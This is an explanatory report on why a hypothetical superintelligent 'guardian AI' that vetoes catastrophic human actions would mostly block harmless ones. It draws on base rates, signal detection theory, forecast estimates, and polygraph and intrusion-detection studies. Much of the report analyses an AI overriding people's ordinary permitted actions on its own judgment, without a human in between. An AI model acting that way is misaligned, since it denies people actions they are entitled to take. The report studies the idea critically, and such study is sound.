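# Base rates and false alarms in a guardian AI that screens for rare catastrophes

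## What is a guardian AI, and what counts as a false alarm?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system with the power to stop human actions that it judges catastrophic. The idea comes from writers who expect new technology, especially in biology and AI, to let small groups or even individuals cause mass destruction, and who doubt that governments could react in time. A guardian AI could predict such an act and prevent it. But it would sometimes be wrong, and because catastrophic acts are a tiny fraction of what people do, most of the actions it stopped might be harmless. Even an intelligent system with good intentions could have this problem.

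### The published proposals

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its built-in goals include preventing the development of technologies that would threaten its other work. It must also avoid acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance, and it must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The nanny is meant to give people more time, because Goertzel thinks that they cannot halt technology, that destruction keeps getting easier, and that an AI that would reliably bring about a good future is much harder to build than a nanny. In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he allows that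 the nanny might permanently prevent the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

Goertzel relies entirely on the gap in intelligence to explain how the nanny would recognise a dangerous project. He asks the reader to picture a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. He goes through more than a dozen complaints about the scheme, from the difficulty of the engineering to its odiousness, but he doesn't include the complaint that the nanny would stop projects that were never dangerous. The closest is the worry that people might learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, to which he replies that a little patience is a virtue.

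Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* objects that a superintelligent nanny would raise the same control problems that make superintelligence dangerous. It instead describes an "AI Police" made from narrow AI, software that lacks general intelligence and compensates with enormous amounts of data. The system would predict what terrorists and unauthorised AI researchers were about to do and stop them beforehand, relying on signs of danger as one relies on smoke as a sign of fire. Turchin does not recommend the plan, which involves one state taking over the world, and says there is nothing good about it. The smoke comparison also illustrates the problem of false alarms, though Turchin does not pursue this, because smoke often comes from something harmless, such as burnt toast.

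On internet forums, "guardian AI" has come to mean a more ambitious system, a superintelligence ordered to foresee and eliminate every threat to civilisation without a single failure.

The most detailed design is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom considers how a world could survive a discovery that made it easy for almost anyone to destroy a city. One answer is a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" reviews it and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer for an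 explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, an arrest may follow. Bostrom estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately, offers the details only as illustration, and does not conclude whether such a system would be desirable on balance.

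In the Panopticon, the AI only raises a flag, and a human decides what happens next. A wrong flag will usually lead to an awkward conversation for the wearer. Goertzel's nanny and the forum guardian act on their own, so each of their errors does more harm.

The cleanest test of the statistical worry uses the version of the guardian most favourable to it. We assume, first, that the system means well, so it never vetoes an action for some purpose of its own. This is a large assumption. The entry on the nanny idea at the forum LessWrong records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. Second, we assume that the system is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adopts, meaning that it thinks far better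 than people do in nearly every field that matters to them. Third, we assume that it can veto, or stop, an action before it happens, with no officer in between. These assumptions rule out malice and ordinary incompetence, but the system still has the difficulty of deciding before anyone can see how things turn out.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every action the guardian screens either would or would not have led to a catastrophe, and the guardian either vetoes it or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes.

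| | Guardian vetoes | Guardian lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Action would have caused a catastrophe | Hit | Miss |
| Action would not have caused a catastrophe | False alarm | Correct pass |

Which row an action belongs in depends on the definition of catastrophe. This report uses Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. A lower threshold would move some actions from the bottom row to the top.

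An action counts as harmless in the table if no catastrophe would have followed had the guardian allowed it, even if the action was risky. Imagine a hundred laboratories, each about to run an experiment with a 1% chance of starting a civilisation-ending pandemic. A guardian that vetoes all hundred scores, on average, one hit and ninety-nine false alarms, even though every experiment was equally reckless and no one could have known beforehand which would end in disaster. Whether a veto was a false alarm is therefore a separate question from whether it was justified.

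Judging whether an action is harmful by its outcome lets us ask how many vetoes prevent a real disaster. If we instead called an action harmful whenever its risk exceeded some level, say 1%, then a guardian that estimated risks correctly and vetoed everything above that level would never raise a false alarm, even when a vetoed action would not have led to disaster.

A drawback of a veto is that nobody sees what would have happened without it. A hit and a false alarm look the same from outside, because in both cases someone wanted to do something and the guardian prevented it. Only a miss can be recognized from what happens next, because the catastrophe occurs.

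Four proportions describe how a guardian performs:

- The base rate, written π, is the share of all screened actions that would in fact cause a catastrophe.
- The hit rate, s, is the share of catastrophic actions that the guardian vetoes. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- The false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that the guardian vetoes. It is also known as the false positive rate, and medical tests usually report its complement, 1 − f, as specificity.
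- Precision is the share of vetoes that stop a real catastrophe.

In the table, the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the total of the bottom row, so it measures how often the guardian vetoes harmless actions. The share of vetoes that are false is the number of false alarms divided by the total of the left-hand column. This share equals one minus precision, and the higher it is, the less reliably a veto indicates danger. People constantly confuse the two measures, partly because of their names.

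A policy can have a very low false alarm rate even when most of its alarms are false. Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". The precision of that policy is 1 in 101, just under 1%, so about 99% of the detentions are false alarms. If a country of ten million people had ten plotters and the policy caught them all, it would also lock up a thousand innocent people, or about one in ten thousand of the innocent population. The false alarm rate would be 0.01%, and a minister could quote that figure to defend the policy without mentioning its precision.

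The example counts people, but a guardian screens actions, so the base rate is even lower. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the penalty, but even those people spend nearly all their time eating, sleeping and answering messages. The value of π also depends on whether the guardian screens every hand movement or only certain actions, such as orders for synthetic DNA. We have no historical record from which to calculate π because, as far as Bostrom can tell, no civilisation has yet destroyed itself with its own inventions.

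### Evidence and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard account of why even a very intelligent guardian could make either kind of error. Radar researchers developed the theory in the early 1950s, and, according to *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015), cognitive scientists quickly adapted it to human decisions. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detection and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to perception.

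*Signal Detection Theory*, by the psychologist Michael Landy, explains the theory with a walk on a foggy night. You hear what might be footsteps, half see a shape, and have to decide whether someone is there. The theory supposes that these clues add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies between occasions because the fog varies, people differ, and your nerves are noisy. An empty street therefore sometimes produces stronger evidence than a street with a person in it.

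A guardian combines everything it knows that points towards catastrophe, such as purchases, messages, laboratory records and the results of its own simulations, into one number that measures the strength of the evidence. In the standard model, the numbers for harmless actions form a bell curve, and those for catastrophic actions form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. Where the curves overlap, the evidence fits either kind of action.

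The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of action. The threshold is a line that the guardian draws across the scale, vetoing everything to the right of it. If c is the position of the threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless action, then

f = 1 − Φ(c) and s = Φ(d′ − c),

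where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The false alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve to the right of the line. The misses are the part of the catastrophic curve to its left.

| Threshold c | False alarm rate | Misses if d′ = 2 | Misses if d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

The table shows that a stricter threshold cuts false alarms but lets more catastrophes through. Bostrom describes a variant of the Panopticon in which the system sends each suspicious feed, anonymised, to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive it if at least 10 of them think it deserves investigation. Raising that minimum to 50 would trouble fewer innocent people, but the authorities would also hear about fewer plotters. Reducing both errors at once takes a larger d′, because moving the threshold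 only trades one for the other. Going from d′ = 2 with the threshold at 1 to d′ = 4 with the threshold at 2 cuts both error rates from 15.9% to 2.3%. Better evidence can increase d′, and so can better reasoning from the same evidence.

The trade-off arises whenever the two distributions of evidence overlap, even if they are not bell curves. The forum proposal faces this trade-off. Bell curves never reach zero, so with them only a threshold that vetoes everything can guarantee no misses.

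The same picture also gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a piece of evidence should count. It is the height of the catastrophic curve at that point on the scale divided by the height of the harmless one, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is catastrophic than if it is harmless. In the standard model, the ratio at evidence strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2), with x measured on the same scale as c. Halfway between the peaks the ratio is 1, so the evidence favours neither side. With d′ = 2, evidence at x = 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 55.

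A ratio of 55 is not enough on its own to justify a veto, because it does not mean that catastrophe is 55 times more likely than not. Landy points out that the probabilities behind such a ratio are, for the person deciding, "in a sense, backwards", because they measure how probable the evidence is, given the kind of action. The guardian already has the evidence and needs to work out how probable each kind of action is, which also requires the base rate.

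According to Landy, the right threshold for an alarm depends on how common the signal is and how much harm each outcome does, and for airport baggage screeners these two factors favour different thresholds. A missed bomb can bring down an aircraft, while a false alarm means a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, which favours a low threshold. But bombs in suitcases are extremely rare, which favours a high one. A guardian AI faces the same conflict with far more at stake and, presumably, a far lower base rate. Its false alarms also do more harm than a baggage search, after which the passenger usually still gets to fly.

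## Why would most vetoes block harmless actions?

Suppose a guardian AI screens a million actions, exactly one of which would cause a catastrophe. Its hit rate is 99% and its false alarm rate is 0.1%. It will almost certainly veto the catastrophic action, but it will also veto about 1,000 of the other 999,999. So roughly 1,000 of its 1,001 vetoes will block actions that would not have caused a catastrophe.

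If the guardian screens 100 million actions, 100 of them catastrophic, it stops 99 catastrophes, misses one, and vetoes about 100,000 harmless actions. That is about 1,010 false alarms for each catastrophe stopped, or a precision of about 0.1%.

This guardian judges 99.9% of all actions correctly. But a guardian that never vetoed anything would judge 99.9999% correctly, because its only mistake in each million actions would be to allow the one catastrophe. When catastrophes are this rare, overall accuracy is almost no guide to whether a guardian is useful or how far to trust one of its vetoes.

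### The formula

The same steps work for any numbers. Let N be the number of actions the guardian screens. Of these, Nπ are catastrophic, and the guardian vetoes a share s of them, which gives Nπs hits. The remaining N(1 − π) actions are harmless, and the guardian vetoes a share f of them, which gives N(1 − π)f false alarms. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of vetoes, and N cancels:

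precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is often easier to use in the form of odds. Dividing the hits by the false alarms gives

odds that a veto is right = π / (1 − π) × s / f

The first factor is the prior odds, the odds that an action is catastrophic before the guardian has looked at it, which are 1 to 999,999 in the example. The second factor, s/f, is the likelihood ratio of a veto, which is 990. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 1,010 that a vetoed action is catastrophic. A veto is strong evidence, since it makes catastrophe nearly a thousand times more likely, but that only raises the probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

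The table keeps the hit rate at 99% and the false alarm rate at 0.1%, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per catastrophe stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98% | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 0.099% | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0099% | 10,101 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00099% | 101,010 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000099% | about 1 million |

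In the top row, the base rate equals the false alarm rate, and about half of the guardian's vetoes are correct. A good rule of thumb for rare events is that most vetoes are false alarms if the base rate is lower than the false alarm rate. A better hit rate barely helps. In the fourth row, a guardian that caught every catastrophe would still veto 1,000 harmless actions for each catastrophe it caught, instead of 1,010. Only a lower false alarm rate makes a large difference, and how low a superintelligence could push it is a separate question.

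### Why people expect otherwise

This result surprises most people. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* retells one of the best-known demonstrations, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Participants read a neighbour's description of Steve, who is shy, helpful, tidy, and fond of order and detail, and say whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most say librarian, because he sounds like one. But farmers in the United States outnumber librarians by more than 11 to 1. Even if the description fitted 40% of librarians and only 10% of farmers, it would fit nearly three farmers for every librarian.

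Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. People judge how well the details match a category and forget how many members each category has. They are prone to the same mistake when a guardian vetoes a project because it resembles one that would lead to a catastrophe. They tend to ask how close the resemblance is and overlook how many harmless projects look just like it.

Steve's puzzle doesn't give the number of farmers, so perhaps the participants didn't think of it. Doctors make a similar mistake in their own field. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, studies have repeatedly found that most physicians do not know how to calculate the probability of disease after a positive test. Its example is a mammogram with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 9%, in a group where 1% of the women have breast cancer. A woman in this group who tests positive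 has about a 9% chance of having cancer.

Part of the trouble is that a hit rate is one of the probabilities that Landy calls "backwards". *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* uses the example of the PSA test for prostate cancer, which comes back positive for about 86% of men who have the disease. This doesn't mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, because his chance of having it is the share of men with positive results who have the disease. Similarly, if a guardian catches 99% of catastrophes, it doesn't follow that 99% of the actions it vetoes would be catastrophic.

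The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better about base-rate problems when they see counts instead of percentages. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the other 990 test positive too. The counts make it easy to see that only 9 of the about 98 women who test positive have cancer.

### What counts as one action?

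The million-action example assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as one action. Suppose someone spends a year preparing an attack. The guardian could count the whole plan as one action, or count each purchase, journey and message separately, which might make ten thousand actions. If only the last step causes the catastrophe, the second way of counting makes the base rate about ten thousand times lower, although the danger is the same.

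Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe the same ambiguity in European law, which defines risk partly by the probability of harm. Any one interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it adds up over all users and days. They warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever definition makes their product look safest.

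A claim by a guardian's makers that it is "99.9% accurate" means very little until we know what it screens. Suppose it screens every action of the world's 8 billion people, and each person takes 1,000 actions a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly stop each person about once a day. If it screened only a million laboratory projects a year, the same rate would produce 1,000 false vetoes a year worldwide.

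The base rate also depends on which actions the guardian screens. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* considers screening for chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy, which affect about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies when the mother is 20 and 1 in 38 when she is 42. The same test has a precision of 2% in the younger group and 34% in the older one. Precision depends on both the test and the population, so the guardian's precision can't be determined from its design alone.

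Some catastrophes have no right unit. Bostrom describes a world in which the climate is so much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours that ordinary driving and farming together destroy civilisation. No single car journey in that world would cause the catastrophe, and cancelling any one journey would not prevent it. By this report's definition, every veto of a journey would be a false alarm, even though vetoing half of them might prevent the catastrophe. The base-rate argument applies to catastrophes that one identifiable choice would cause, such as releasing a pathogen or launching a first strike.

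### Counting by the year

We can compare true and false vetoes without deciding what counts as one action. Precision is the share of vetoes that are true, so we can calculate it by counting true vetoes and all vetoes over a year. Suppose we split every plan into ten steps, but the guardian still stops the same plans, once each. The number of actions rises tenfold, and the base rate and the false alarm rate each fall to a tenth of what they were. Precision stays the same because the numbers of true and false vetoes haven't changed.

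A thought experiment from astronomy shows how this works. Hair (2012), in *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias*, imagines a telescope that collects a million brief radio signals, ten of which come from an alien civilisation. A program with error rates of 0.1% sorts them. Someone who neglected the base rate would celebrate the first detection, but only about 1% of the detections are real. Hair then supposes that the telescope picks up 1,000 signals a day, so that a real one arrives every hundred days on average and the program raises about one false alarm a day. We can get the same 1% by comparing these two rates, without knowing the total number of signals.

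For a guardian, let λ be the number of human choices per year that would each cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped them, and let F be the number of false vetoes per year, over the whole world. Then

precision = λs / (λs + F)

and the guardian is wrong more often than right whenever F is larger than λs.

Suppose that human choices would cause a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year, or about once per thousand years. A guardian that never missed one would issue one true veto per thousand years. If it also issued one false veto in that time, half its vetoes would be correct. With one false veto per century, 9% would be correct. With one a year, the share would fall to 0.1%, and with one a day, to about 1 in 365,000.

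The allowance of one mistake per millennium covers all of humanity. If 8 billion people share it, each person's chance of a wrongful veto in a given year has to stay below 1 in 8 trillion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, about nine centuries out of ten contain no catastrophe to stop, and every veto the guardian issued in those centuries would be a false alarm.

The yearly version of the argument is harder to dispute than the million-action example because it depends on only two quantities, the number of catastrophes that would happen without the guardian and the number of times the guardian wrongly intervenes. In the million-action example, a critic can object that one in a million is an arbitrary number, or that a sensible guardian would ignore people eating breakfast. Ignoring breakfast raises the base rate, but it removes no false vetoes unless the guardian had been vetoing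 breakfasts.

### How often would human choices cause a catastrophe?

We have no historical record from which to estimate λ or π. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the two main schools of statistics disagree about the probability of events that have never happened. A strict frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may put it at zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and arrives at a figure above zero. The published figures are therefore judgements, and it is doubtful how reliable such judgements are for probabilities this small.

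The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in May and June 2026. The survey covered the risk of an event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, which is close to Bostrom's threshold of 15%. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such an event by 2100, from any cause, at 15%. For an AI-related event, the figure is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. A world with a guardian AI would presumably have had rapid progress.

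A 15% chance spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.2% a year. The experts' forecasts for AI in the rapid scenario rise from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, which is also about 0.2% a year, so an even spread is a reasonable approximation. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises an earlier tournament that had similar results. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%, which are roughly 0.3% and 0.1% a year.

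Forecasts for particular causes mostly use a lower death threshold. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey in which experts gave a 5% chance, and superforecasters 1%, to a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025.

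Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separately estimated the risk from deliberate biological attacks by people working alone or in very small groups. He puts the chance that such an attack starts an epidemic at 0.15% a year, or 1% a year if AI systems help with both the laboratory work and the planning and nobody adds new safeguards.

| Event | Forecast | Chance per year | One event every | Source |
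|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies, any cause, rapid AI progress | 15% by 2100 | 0.2% | 460 years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, related to AI, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 700 years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, related to AI, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | 3,700 years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Nuclear war killing at least 10 million | 1% to 5% by 2045 | 0.05% to 0.26% | 400 to 2,000 years | Belfer Center |
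| Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | 0.3% to 1.5% a year | 0.3% to 1.5% | 70 to 330 years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Epidemic from a lone attacker, no help from AI | 0.15% a year | 0.15% | 670 years | Righetti |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some disasters twice. They also don't measure exactly what the guardian needs. The top row includes natural pandemics, which no veto of a human action would stop. Nuclear wars can result from a long series of decisions by several governments, and it may be hard to say which decision was the catastrophic one. Most of the epidemics in the last two rows would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population, which is over 1.2 billion people. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths. All these problems make the true value of λ lower than the table suggests.

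The forecasts behind the medians differ widely. Righetti's 90% range for the lone attacker runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a factor of 70. One member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. That forecaster put the chance of a million deaths due to AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives an overall chance of 40% for that many deaths.

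Estimates are higher still when the definition of catastrophe is broader. In February 2026, the crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030. That is nearly 2% a year, but the question also counts outbreaks among animals and plants, and accidents as well as attacks. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, using a definition of catastrophe that could include a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030.

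Accidents are the hardest to quantify, because whoever makes the choice believes it is safe. Bostrom's example is the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. The scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, most likely 6, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, physicists in the same weapons programme had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the earlier one.

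This disagreement has little effect on the share of the guardian's vetoes that would be false, though. One Samotsvety forecaster's figures imply a 40% chance of disaster over ten years, or about 5% a year. If every disaster came from a single choice that a guardian could veto, and the guardian caught them all, it would make one true veto every 20 years on average. Just one false veto a year, anywhere in the world, would make 95% of its vetoes false. At the median expert's 0.2% a year, 99.8% would be false.

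### If mass destruction became easy

The forecasts describe a world where causing a catastrophe is difficult, but Bostrom worries more about one where it becomes easy. In his thought experiment "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that every large population contains a few people who would use one, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those who would do so even at great personal sacrifice the "apocalyptic residual". He puts this group at more than one person in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of more than 8 billion.

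One bomb would destroy a city but kill far less than the threshold of 15% of humanity, so the catastrophe in this story takes hundreds of attacks. Bostrom also describes a variant in which five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could release a biological agent that kills billions. In that variant a single group is enough, and he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

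A common reply is that hardly anybody wants a global catastrophe. Most terrorists want things a global catastrophe would not bring them, such as publicity or political concessions, and the few who want destruction for its own sake may be too isolated or incompetent to cause one. As evidence, Righetti notes that Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, possibly because an epidemic would also kill their own side. He also cites a database of terrorist plots that lists only 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. But he gives reasons for doubt too. Lone attackers have fewer people they would want to spare, some extremist ideologies call for human extinction, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo might have tried a virus if it had had access to modern biology.

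From this record, Righetti estimates that for every million people able to make a dangerous virus, between 0.01 and 0.3 would try in a given year. These figures are far lower than Bostrom's one in a million, but they are yearly rates of attempts, and Bostrom is counting people. If one person in a million made such an attempt once during an adult life of 50 years, the yearly rate would be 0.02 per million, which is within Righetti's range. The two may therefore not disagree much about how rare the motive is.

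They differ much more over how many people have the means. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people today could carry out such an attack, and his estimates imply roughly one attempt per century. In "easy nukes", everyone could. If we apply Righetti's lowest rate to 8 billion people, we get about 80 attempts a year. This stretches his figure well beyond the case he made it for, but it shows that the reply about motives is not enough, because even a very rare wish would lead to many attempts if everyone could act on it.

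In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos uses this reasoning to model how long civilisations last. He multiplies one parameter for how deadly a civilisation's biotechnology is by another for its psychology and sociology, and finds that the expected lifetime is less than the inverse of the product. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts numbers into the equation. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. If only the 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars could do it, with the same motive, the median would be 251 years. λ is 0.18 a year in the first case and under 0.003 in the second.

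Bostrom adds that the precise size of the apocalyptic residual matters less to the danger than it seems to. Halving it would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers such destruction would take. The size matters more to the guardian's precision. If there are half as many attackers, there are half as many true vetoes, so it takes only half as many false vetoes for most vetoes to be wrong.

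If λ were 80 a year, and each attempt could end civilisation, the yearly argument would be much weaker. A guardian could wrongly stop somebody every four or five days and still be right half the time. That standard is demanding for a system that watches 8 billion people, but it is 80,000 times more lenient than one mistake per thousand years. The base rate per action would still be only about 1 in 37 trillion if people take 1,000 actions a day. So we can't conclude from a tiny base rate per action alone that most vetoes are false; we also have to know how many false vetoes the guardian issues.

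With the error rates from the million-action example, though, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for every attacker. Suppose the guardian assesses each person once a year, and all 8,000 of Bostrom's attackers strike in the same year. It would catch 7,920 of them and also stop about 8 million innocent people. The ratio is about the same as before because one attacker in a million people is the same base rate as one catastrophe in a million actions.

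The hit rate, which hardly affected precision, becomes critical in such a world. If catastrophic choices come once in a thousand years, a guardian that catches 99% of them misses one every 100,000 years on average. If there are 80 a year, the same guardian has only a 45% chance of catching them all in its first year, and a single miss could be fatal. To catch more, the guardian would have to lower its threshold, and it would then also stop more innocent people.

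## What have people found when screening for other rare threats?

Nobody has built a guardian AI, but governments and companies have spent decades screening for other rare and very harmful things, such as spies, attacks on computer networks, nuclear missiles and orders for the DNA of dangerous viruses. As far as anyone can tell, most of their alarms have been false. The harm these false alarms did depended largely on what people did between the alarm and the response.

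### Spies and the polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. Police use it on suspects, but some US agencies also use it to screen their own staff for spies, when there is no particular crime to investigate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this screening, particularly at the US Department of Energy's laboratories.

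The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, which is a base rate of 1 in 1,000. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the bell-curve model, that is a d′ of about 1.8. It then compared a low threshold, called "suspicious", with a high one, called "friendly".

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
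| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| False alarms per spy caught | 200 | 20 |

Raising the threshold removes more than 1,500 false alarms, but 95% of the employees who fail are still loyal. The higher threshold also lets eight of the ten spies pass, and passing may make them seem more trustworthy than before. The council talked to officials in several agencies and found a widespread belief that passing the test clears a person of suspicion.

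The same polygraph test does far better on criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. A detective could use the polygraph for years, find that nearly everyone who failed was guilty, and not know how badly it would work on employees who are almost all loyal. When the National Research Council varied the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of false alarms per spy.

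These figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy in security screening. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which concerned a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Examiners in security screening ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may not be sure of the right answer. Honest people may also fear that the examiner won't believe them, and this fear can produce the same bodily responses as lying. For this reason, the council expected only modest gains from better technique.

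The real base rate is probably also lower than 1 in 1,000. The council mentions that the FBI had caught one major spy, Robert Hanssen, among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If he was the only one, the low threshold in the table would flag about 20,000 loyal agents for each spy it caught.

False alarms did serious damage at the Central Intelligence Agency. An official commission that the council cites found that the agency once had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases". The officers involved could not do their normal work, sometimes for years, and morale suffered badly. Other agencies avoided this by failing very few people. In one set of 8,784 examinations at the Department of Defense, only 290 people, or 3%, reacted significantly or volunteered important information. The council took this low figure as a sign that the threshold was so high that most spies would pass. It thought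 that three such tests during Hanssen's 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. It acknowledged that doctors also use imperfect tests, but they seldom do so to screen for very rare diseases. When they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or they have a better second test for people who test positive, which the polygraph lacks. An agency that screened its staff anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

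The council did see some value in deterrence, because people who believe the test works may not dare to spy. A guardian would presumably deter some attackers too. That would make the world safer but lower the guardian's precision, since a smaller share of the people it stopped would be real attackers.

### Attacks on computer networks

Software that watches a network for intruders has to find a few suspicious entries in an enormous log. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson modelled a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. In the model, two attacks a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate of attack records is 2 in 100,000.

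Suppose the software catches every attack. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 66%, so about a third of its alarms are false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision is only about 2%. If it treats every ten records as one event, it then raises 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. The hit rate again makes little difference. Software that caught only 70% of the attacks, with the lower false alarm rate, would still have a precision of 58%.

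Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests of two main kinds of detector. Signature detectors look for patterns that experts have already identified as attacks, while anomaly detectors learn what is normal and flag whatever is unusual. The best signature detectors came close to the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, though partly in a test with simulated traffic. Most of the anomaly detectors had far higher rates. For the weaker systems, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real.

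The signature detectors, however, caught far fewer attacks of kinds their designers hadn't seen. This matters for a guardian because nobody has seen a human action destroy civilisation. A guardian could use signatures for some known dangers, such as the genetic sequence of smallpox. For a new kind of disaster, it would have to rely on something closer to anomaly detection, unless it understood the world well enough to work out an action's consequences directly.

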